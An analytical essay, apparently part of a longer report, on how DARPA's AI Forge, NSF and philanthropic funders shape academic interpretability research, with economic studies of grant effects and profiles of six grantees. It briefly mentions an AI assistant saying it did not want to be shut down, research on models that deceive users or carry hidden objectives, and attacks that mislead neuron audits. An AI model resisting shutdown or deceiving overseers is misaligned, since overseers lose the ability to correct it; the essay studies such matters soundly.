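Each university can submit only one abstract across all three priorities, so a group that studies circuits must first compete with colleagues in robotics and computer security. If two groups at the same university apply anyway, the organisers evaluate only the first abstract that meets the rules. Professors whose university does not choose their abstract can still join any number of bids led by other universities.

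In June DARPA expected projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, but in the first cycle it capped them at $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead. At a 55% indirect cost rate, with the exemptions in the sample budget described earlier, about $1.04 million would be left for research. That is still a lot for one year. The largest grants in NSF's 2023 safety programme were also $1.5 million, but they could cover four years. Applicants to AI Forge also list their computing costs outside the main budget.

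That computing comes through the cloud, at least in the first cycle, and applicants estimate how much processing time or how many model credits they need. In its answers to applicants, GovSignals doesn't promise access to the weights or activations of companies' models. Without that access, a team working on causal interpretability would have to use open models on rented processors, although the point of involving the companies was to bring academics closer to the best systems. AI Forge would be an obvious place to try Bau, McGrath and colleagues' proposal that companies run experiments for outside researchers.

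Only US citizens and permanent residents can be lead or co-lead investigators, and the lead must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. Someone on an H-1B work visa can take part as a faculty researcher or technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a justification and two identity documents and get approval before the pitch stage. National laboratories cannot take part, even as partners.

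Teams should release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence. GovSignals encourages Apache 2.0, which lets anyone, including companies, use and modify the software. DARPA had told universities unwilling to share intellectual property not to respond.

### Nearly 130 universities and a new agenda

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request and described them as an academic "mobilization". The eight-page responses show that university administrators wanted to be eligible for the money. DARPA had also asked each university to rank the three priorities, which would show how many cared most about interpretability, but it did not publish the rankings with the total.

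In late August GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The list included Northeastern, home of the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), but not Stanford or Princeton, where two recipients from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call had worked.

DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year. If that meant twelve and every institution on the list applied, fewer than one in ten would win. If the awards were split evenly among the priorities, four would fund interpretability projects nationwide.

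The first cycle had closed by the autumn, when GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* set out the agenda for the second. It promised a schedule on 23 October and named no winners from the first cycle. The number of challenges had fallen from fifteen to nine, and the number on interpretability from five to two. Those two covered predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them. DARPA had moved the science challenge to a new priority, AI assurance, where it fits much better. Automated explanations and agents no longer had their own challenges, though a team could probably work on either under one of the new headings.

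DARPA had said from the start that it would revise the challenges every six months because the technology changes so quickly. At that rate, a student would see ten versions of the list during a five-year doctorate. Unsuccessful teams can revise their ideas and try again in a later cycle, as long as the ideas match the new challenges. A group that spent the summer designing a system for automatic explanations has already had to find a new way to describe it.

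### What NSF was doing meanwhile

NSF joined AI Forge during a difficult period. From April 2025 it cancelled more than a thousand existing grants, many of them on education, diversity or misinformation. The White House's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut the agency by more than half, to about $3.9 billion, but Congress rejected most of that cut.

Interpretability does not seem to have been a target. NSF's agreement with Northeastern survived, and NDIF was still serving researchers in mid-2026. The greater risk was probably to ordinary investigator-led grants like the one behind Network Dissection. A professor who expects a smaller NSF to fund fewer proposals has less reason to spend an existing grant on a side question.

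The administration wanted more AI research. The agency invests more than $700 million a year in AI, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*. The title uses a term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed NSF to adopt. NSF now dates its support for "super intelligence research" to the early 1960s, which is true only if the new term means the same as "AI". CAISI has also changed its name, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

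Much of NSF's new spending helps scientists use AI. NSF awarded $83 million for data systems to support AI-driven science, about nine times what it promised for NDIF. It also invited groups of institutions to set up regional AI hubs. According to the terms CU Boulder sent its staff, NSF pays for coordination, training and course development, but members must find their own funding for any new computing. An interpretability group would therefore get new GPUs through a hub only if the hub's members bought them.

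AI Forge was one of the few new federal programmes to name interpretability as a goal, and NSF was its junior partner. The head of NSF's technology and partnerships directorate, which exists to advance American competitiveness, represented the agency at the launch. Of the thirteen government sponsors that GovSignals lists, only NSF and CAISI come from outside defence and intelligence. The launch statements give no budget for either agency. Under the funding cap, twelve projects would cost at most $18 million a year before computing. By comparison, DARPA spent more than $2 billion on AI in the years after 2018, according to its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*.

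### The case for the programme

Marge argues that the market will not produce what the armed forces need. Companies build AI for speed and usefulness, while military users need to verify that a system can be trusted under attack. Universities have the students and a wider range of ideas than companies, but they lack the companies' computing power. In *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's launch announcement, Marge described the programme as covering research that needs both scale and depth and that neither universities nor companies can easily do alone.

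The argument about computing is strong, because NDIF offers academics only modest hardware for large models. The argument about the market is weaker for interpretability than for the programme's other subjects, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind already fund their own interpretability teams, and a bank whose agent makes a bad trade after 200 steps would also pay to learn which step was to blame. The military's needs differ most where an enemy is trying to fool the system, because an explanation that is accurate on ordinary inputs may be wrong on inputs designed to mislead the system.

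The open licences are a clear benefit. DARPA wants tools, standards and benchmarks that everybody in the forum can share, and a permissive licence lets people outside it use them too. A civilian safety researcher in Toronto could use a method that the Pentagon paid for. This is better for the field than a classified programme, which DARPA could have chosen.

### Short projects, eligibility and military aims

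Twelve months is very short for research that starts with hiring, whereas DARPA's earlier explainable-AI teams had four years. A professor who wins an award in January may not have a new postdoc until the summer, and the team must give its demonstration at the end of the year. Groups that already have the people and a working method will do best. Reverse-engineering a large part of a model is not realistic in a year, although the causal challenge seems to call for it. A more sensible project would test whether a circuit the team already understands can predict failures.

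Six-monthly cycles make up for some of this, since a successful team could apply again. But a student cannot plan a thesis around the chance of a second grant, and the next list of challenges may not include the subject.

The citizenship rule excludes people whom other funders welcome, such as the UK's Challenge Fund, which was open to academics anywhere. Under AI Forge, an assistant professor on a work visa could invent the method and run the experiments, but someone else would have to lead the project. The rule may also discourage people who are allowed to take part. After a watchdog criticised understaffing, the Pentagon plans to use AI to check the professors it funds for ties to China (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*). Experts warned that the software could misunderstand research partnerships and so miss real espionage.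 Presumably, it could also flag innocent co-authors for the same reason.

The rule is also hard to reconcile with the open licence. Restricting who leads the project does little to keep the results from a rival if anyone can download them. The rule makes more sense as protection for what the team sees during the work, such as unreleased software or data from the agencies.

Some professors will object to the military purpose. DARPA's report opens with AI entering "warfighting functions", including systems that act too fast for traditional human oversight. A method that makes such a system easier to understand may prevent a terrible mistake, but it may also persuade a commander to use the system. Refusing the money does not keep the work out of military hands, since the Pentagon can read published papers. It does affect which problems a professor's group works on, and a large enough programme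 could change that for a whole department.

DARPA's definition of success creates a related difficulty. The agency hypothesizes that this research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Under the 2021 alignment call, an interpretability tool would have been most valuable when it gave developers a reason not to release a model. DARPA's causal challenge would allow that result, because an audit can produce unfavorable findings about a system. The team would then have to present those findings to a council whose members hope to use such systems and whose advisers include companies that sell them.

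## Did the money change what academics studied?

DARPA designed AI Forge on the assumption that professors will work on a problem if someone describes it and pays for it. That assumption is hard to test for interpretability, because AI companies, independent researchers on web forums and the universities' own language specialists were moving into the subject while funders were writing their calls for proposals.

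One explanation for academics' interest is that safety money redirected their research. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe an established community of university researchers who studied language models and a newer one whose members often joined because they feared an AI catastrophe. The newer community made the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" fashionable, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the field's "financial and social context" now encourages the older community to adopt it. "Funders need grant recipients," they write. They add that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, have given out millions of dollars for mechanistic research.

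Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think funders are following companies instead. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that attention to mechanistic work should depend on its track record, not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". The blog Astral Codex Ten similarly describes encouraging early results followed by tens of millions of dollars in funding.

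Alternatively, grants may have made little difference, and academics may have come because they had powerful open models to study, interested students and conferences that would publish the results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the subject suits academics because it resembles basic science and much of it doesn't need a huge computing budget. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history also supports this explanation. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, on analysing language models, took place in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any Association for Computational Linguistics conference. The association gave interpretability its own conference track in 2020, a year before Open Philanthropy's call.

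### The price of changing direction

Economists have measured how much funding changes what scientists in other fields study. The best-known study, *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) by Kyle Myers of Harvard, used 2002 to 2009 data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs both open competitions and targeted calls for proposals. It compared the terms in each scientist's published abstracts with those in each call's objectives, according to a summary of an early version by ACSH, a science advocacy group.

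Rivals complicate the analysis. A bigger budget attracts more applicants, which puts other applicants off, so a scientist who ignores a generous call may care a great deal about money and simply expect a crowd. Myers (2023), in *The Economics of Science*, a set of teaching slides, dealt with this in two steps. Myers first predicted who would apply from similarity and budget alone, and added up the predictions for everybody else to get the number of rivals each scientist would expect. The second step estimated each scientist's own choice:

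Pr(apply) = α + σ × similarity + φ × budget + δ × expected rivals

Here σ is the pull of a familiar topic, φ the pull of money and δ the effect of competition. If the expected number of rivals stays the same, a call that is less similar to a scientist's past work by an amount ΔS is equally attractive only if its budget rises by

ΔP = (σ/φ) × ΔS

Moving scientists to a new topic is expensive when familiarity matters much more to them than money. Myers estimated an elasticity of about 0.1, so a 10% increase in expected funding changes the similarity of the work by about 1%. According to the abstract of the 2018 working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a shift of one standard deviation requires a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That shift is small. In ACSH's example, a vaccine researcher keeps the same laboratory animal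 and approach but changes the virus.

According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a funding call had roughly 100 times as much effect on a scientist's decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. Most of the people a call attracts are therefore already doing similar work. Targeted research costs more, but Myers found that this may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply.

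Accounts of the same research differ on how long the change lasts. ACSH reported that many researchers returned to their main interests when the award ended, while Myers wrote in 2023 slides that the redirections persist.

The NIH price probably overstates the cost of changing subject in machine learning. A biologist who switches may need new animals, equipment and permits, while a student who moves from image models to language models can keep the same GPUs and most of the same software. But the student's supervisor still has a reputation with reviewers in the old subject.

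### What happens to the applicants who lose

If a call works by paying people to do the research, the winners should move towards its topic and the losers should not. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, tested this on 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018. They used software to score how closely each scientist's papers resembled the text of the call, before and after. They then matched applicants with similar scientists in Sweden who could have applied but didn't, and calculated

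effect = (applicants after − applicants before) − (non-applicants after − non-applicants before)

Subtracting the second bracket removes any drift that the whole field shared. Over five years, applicants moved towards the call by 12.3% of a standard deviation more than non-applicants. For rejected applicants alone, the figure was 11.6%. Winners moved no further than rejected applicants, and there were weak signs that young winners, particularly men, moved less.

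Mancuso and Broström think that writing a proposal changes applicants, who develop an idea, find collaborators and look for money elsewhere if they are rejected. On this view, a call for proposals works like a prize, encouraging many people to work on a subject while paying only a few of them. But the applicants may have been moving towards the topic anyway. Matching on past papers reduces that risk but cannot rule it out, since a scientist may have a new interest they haven't yet published on.

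The Swedish study also followed only lead scientists, but most of a grant pays for students and postdocs, whose careers may change more than their professor's.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of academics how hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms would affect their research. Longer grants made academics more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed. Most effects were small, and Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who applies more than how the winners work. By that finding, AI Forge's twelve-month limit would influence research mainly by discouraging professors whose ideas need longer from applying.

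If interpretability follows the same pattern, money from the 2021 call should have gone mainly to people who already worked on the subject. The call may also have influenced some unsuccessful applicants.

### Who had the idea first

Dates offer a rough test of whether funders led or followed. The table compares three subjects that funders have named in their calls.

| Subject | Early research | When it became prominent | When funders named it |
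|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | University studies linking language models' behaviour to single neurons and attention heads, 2017–2020 | OpenAI's Circuits articles, from March 2020 | Open Philanthropy, October 2021 |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Sparse codes for language representations, 2018 | Anthropic and an independent group, 2023 | Open Philanthropy, February 2025, when it wanted alternatives |
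| Deception | Probes for true and false statements, by 2023 | Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, March 2025 | Open Philanthropy, October 2021; UK AI Security Institute, July 2025; Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |

Open Philanthropy clearly followed a company in funding circuits research. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in the Circuits articles, which ran until April 2021. Six months later, by then at Anthropic, he wrote Open Philanthropy's request for more of the same research. The idea also had a history in universities. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that researchers first applied activation patching, the method behind causal tracing, to neural networks in 2020. A popular guide to the field later credited the method to a 2022 paper by Meng, Bau and colleagues. It counted the method as mechanistic interpretability but not the paper.

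The link between funding and research is less clear for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2021, Open Philanthropy published Olah's question of whether researchers could unfold a network whose neurons each respond to several unrelated things, which is what SAEs attempt. The best-known answer came about two years later from Anthropic and, independently, from a group that included Lee Sharkey, not from Open Philanthropy's university grantees. Amodei acknowledges that the tool already existed in signal processing. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the burst of follow-up research to the promise of Anthropic's results, not to any funding call.

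The strongest evidence that funders led academics is in research on deception. Olah's 2021 list included the question of whether a language model is deliberately deceiving the person it is talking to, when most academics who probed language models were looking for grammar and facts. But the question came from somebody at a company. By the time Schmidt Sciences devoted a whole call to deception in 2026, researchers had been training probes on true and false statements for about three years. The call's effect on academics will not appear in papers for some time, because Schmidt Sciences has not yet announced any winners.

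This test can miss a funder's earlier influence. A paper's date shows when the research was finished, and a professor may have chosen the topic a year or two earlier after talking with a funder. Open Philanthropy had also supported AI safety research for years before 2021. Still, a call for proposals cannot have caused papers published before it was written, and many of the methods the funders wanted were in such papers.

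### Six professors before and after

The latest version of Open Philanthropy's April 2022 award list includes six university researchers under interpretability. If the money redirected these academics, their research after the awards should differ from their research before.

David Bau's research changed little. He had been dissecting image networks since 2017 and was already locating facts in GPT-2 XL before the award. His later papers on mass editing and function vectors continued that work on larger models.

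Yonatan Belinkov had studied the internals of language systems for even longer. In 2017 Belinkov and colleagues tested what translation models learn about the structure of words, and in 2018 Belinkov completed a doctoral thesis at MIT on how translation and speech-recognition systems represent language internally. Belinkov also helped found BlackboxNLP. After 2022 the methods changed from probes and single neurons to circuits, the direction Olah's call favoured, but many researchers without Open Philanthropy's money made the same change.

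Ruth Fong's latest research before the award was close to DARPA's interests. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which Fong co-wrote, tested four ways of explaining image classifiers on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations made people trust the system even when it was wrong, and did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper appeared a month before Open Philanthropy's deadline. The evaluators were evidently willing to back a researcher whose strength was experiments on users, although Olah had asked mainly for reverse-engineering.

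Eugene Belilovsky's group moved closer to the funder's concerns. Researchers often try to identify what a neuron does by finding the inputs that activate it most. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that someone could alter an image network so that this method misleads an auditor about its neurons. In this case an outside attacker does the deceiving, however, and Olah worried mainly about a model that deceives on its own.

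The clearest change is in Roger Grosse's research. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), written with colleagues at Anthropic, estimates which training texts contributed most to a particular answer. One test used a conversation in which an AI assistant said it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential texts shared few words with the conversation but were related to it more abstractly. This subject is much closer to Open Philanthropy's concerns than to ordinary machine learning. But a university could not easily have trained and studied a model of that size, so Anthropic's involvement probably mattered more than the grant.

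Surya Ganguli later won a second safety award, from the UK's Alignment Project, for a new way of training networks. The award funds learning theory rather than interpretability.

All six already worked on neural networks, as Myers's results would predict. Several moved towards language models or safety questions, but so did the field as a whole. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe many researchers moving from image models to language models after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, including the Circuits researchers themselves. Comparing the six before and after the grant would attribute that wider shift to the grant. Mancuso and Broström's method would subtract the shift, but it can't be applied to only six people with no comparison group.

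The money made a more visible difference to individual careers. In September 2023 Open Philanthropy paid for Sam Marks to join Bau's group as a postdoc. A month later Marks and Max Tegmark of MIT released their research on how language models represent true and false statements, too soon for the grant to have prompted it. By 2025 Marks was leading the hidden-objective audit at Anthropic. The grant helped him stay in the subject by funding a short university post between his doctorate and a company job.

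### How much money there was

Safety funders have spent little compared with governments. NSF alone invests more than $700 million a year in AI, according to its 2026 figures. The table compares that figure with early interpretability funding, assuming that all the April 2022 awards lasted two years.

| Money | Total | Per year | Compared with NSF's yearly AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability awards, April 2022 (estimate) | $3.6m–$6m | $1.8m–$3m | 0.3–0.4% |
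| All awards from the same call | $16.6m | $8.3m | 1.2% |
| NSF's National Deep Inference Fabric, 2024–2028 | $9m | $2.25m | 0.3% |

By 2025 the safety funders had grown. Open Philanthropy expected to spend $40 million on its new call, Schmidt Sciences ran two rounds of about $10 million each, and the Alignment Project raised £27 million, or roughly $36 million. These total about $96 million, a seventh of NSF's yearly figure. The comparison makes the safety funders look larger than they were, because some of this money will be spent over several years, some went to nonprofits, and interpretability was only one topic among many. American academic science as a whole is a $100 billion enterprise, according to Bertolotti, Myers and Tham.

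These sums seem too small to have changed what many established professors studied. The average April 2022 award was about $602,000, or roughly $300,000 a year. At the NIH price, that would cover less than a third of one small change in one scientist's research direction. Even if redirecting a machine-learning researcher costs a third as much as redirecting a biologist, each grant could have paid for only a small change.

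A funder can change a small field without persuading established professors to switch topics. After Open Philanthropy's low overhead, a grant of $300,000 a year pays for about two and a half postdocs. Three such grants could double the number of people working on circuits in a country with only a few groups.

Bertolotti and colleagues also estimate that, under the current allocation, science budgets would have to grow by about 40% to match the gain from distributing the existing money differently. If the choice of recipients matters that much, a funder that chooses well can have more influence than its budget suggests.

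### A culture with its own channels

Some critics focus more on how the subject acquired its priorities than on how much money it received. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues treat AI safety as an epistemic culture, meaning a community with its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They trace it to the connected ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself. They argue that these ideas spread through online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. They contrast this community with others that investigate well-documented harms AI already causes.

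Ordinary university grants are not among the four channels Ahmed and colleagues describe, so if they are right, counting grants misses much of the influence. A student who reads a forum, takes career advice there and enters a competition may arrive at graduate school already wanting to study circuits, and no grant database would record why. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the same route. Until mid-2023, members of the mechanistic community shared most of their research on forums, chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and a mentoring scheme called MATS became a main entry point for people from outside machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe's remark about "free pizza" refers to student societies at elite universities where members discuss existential risk over meals.

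Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related criticism that safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions but may have lost some of its strengths. In one of Saphra and Wiegreffe's examples, language researchers had argued for years about whether probes find anything the model uses, and had worked out better controls, before newcomers met the same problems. One academic joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". This matters to funders because reviewers drawn from the newer community may fund work that the older one has already published.

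The criticism applies much less to the university grantees than to the community around them. Belinkov came from the older community, and Bau from computer vision. Belinkov's European grant funds work on bias and invented facts, both present-day harms, and Olah's example of a circuit worth finding was one that linked women with nursing. Open Philanthropy may have brought the two communities closer overall by paying people from the older one to work on the newer one's questions. Saphra and Wiegreffe would welcome that, since they end by urging the two to connect. They also warn that the safety community may turn away from mechanistic work, and that "some generous resources could disappear".

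### Does mechanistic work deserve the money?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability research should get less support. They mainly argue that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody explains by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind, which is under a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model by about a billion to one. If such a short summary captured what the model does, they argue, engineers could have built a far smaller model. Summaries also leave out rare cases first, and accidents tend to happen in those cases.

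They also cite past results. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in one task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those parts performed less well, so other parts of the model must also have mattered. In the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different dataset. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns as "roughly nonexistent".

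Hendrycks and Hiscott count the failure of saliency maps, the heat maps of explainable AI, against mechanistic interpretability. But Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that Olah coined the term to distinguish circuit analysis from those maps. The compression argument is also strongest against explaining a whole model. An auditor who wants to know whether a model represents one statement as false only needs to explain a small part of it, and that explanation might be short. Olah hoped that a tiny fraction of a network would turn out to do all its social reasoning. Hendrycks and Hiscott's best reply would be that nobody has found such a part in a large model.

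Their alternative is representation engineering. Researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks helped develop the method, so he has an interest in where the money goes. It counts as interpretability in the broad sense, and function vectors from Bau's group work in a similar way. When Hendrycks and colleagues published the approach in 2023, Belinkov called the work important but complained that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. The older community had much the same complaint about supporters of mechanistic work.

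Their article was partly a response to Amodei, who had made the opposite case a month earlier. He thinks Anthropic and others are racing to understand AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. He said Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had begun to trace circuits through them. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027.

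These results rebut the claim that nothing has worked, but they do not resolve Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about scale. Amodei suspects that even a small model has a billion or more concepts, so 30 million is perhaps 3% of them. He also concedes a gap between theory and practical value. The evidence offered for closing that gap was the hidden-objective audit, but the successful teams could also search the training data.

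Anthropic stands to gain if academics follow this advice. Amodei writes that the company will try to use interpretability commercially to create "a unique advantage", particularly in industries that need explanations for decisions. He also advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and mentions that the company invests in interpretability start-ups. Public and charitable grants train students Anthropic could hire and produce published methods it does not have to invent. He also uses the race to argue for export controls on chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, and against requiring companies to examine their models this way yet. This does not make his argument wrong, but funders should not treat it as independent advice.

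Amodei's essay is also evidence that publication and jobs were not enough to draw academics into interpretability. In a footnote he reports "substantial cultural resistance in academia" and mentions reports that a major conference had rejected a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability on weak grounds. The conference had hosted such a workshop in 2024, so the resistance was not constant. If the resistance was serious, grants may have mattered more than their size suggests, because they let professors work on something their departments did not yet respect.

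Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, replied to sceptics of the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He described a rapidly growing number of success stories, but said that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. He wrote the essay for a meeting on the next five years of interpretability, which Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, had organised. Companies therefore influence academics through invitations as well as jobs, and this influence does not appear in any grant record.

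### What the grant records leave out

The public data do not show how much each of these influences mattered. Open Philanthropy published only a total for the April 2022 awards, so outsiders cannot work out how much each professor received. It also removed the two recipients without institutions from its list, so anyone using the current version would conclude that the interpretability money went only to universities.

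Acknowledgements in papers name funders but not amounts. Recent papers from Belinkov's group name several funders, and one that paid for a student would be listed in the same sentence as one that paid for a week of computing. Acknowledgements also don't show when money moves between projects. Suppose a professor planned to study circuits with an NSF grant, then won philanthropic money for the same project and spent the NSF money on image compression. The circuits paper would thank the philanthropist, but the extra research that the philanthropist caused would be about image compression.

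The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on rejected applicants. In Sweden, Mancuso and Broström found that grant winners shifted their research towards the call's topic no more than rejected applicants did. They could make this comparison only because the foundation gave them the names of everyone who had applied. Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute publish only the winners. The records also leave out professors who read a call, disliked its view of AI risk and never applied, although their choices are part of how a funder shapes a subject.

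Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, could fill much of that gap by sharing its 2022 applications with researchers in confidence. January 2027 will be five years after the deadline, the same period that Mancuso and Broström used, so funded and rejected applicants would both have published enough to compare.
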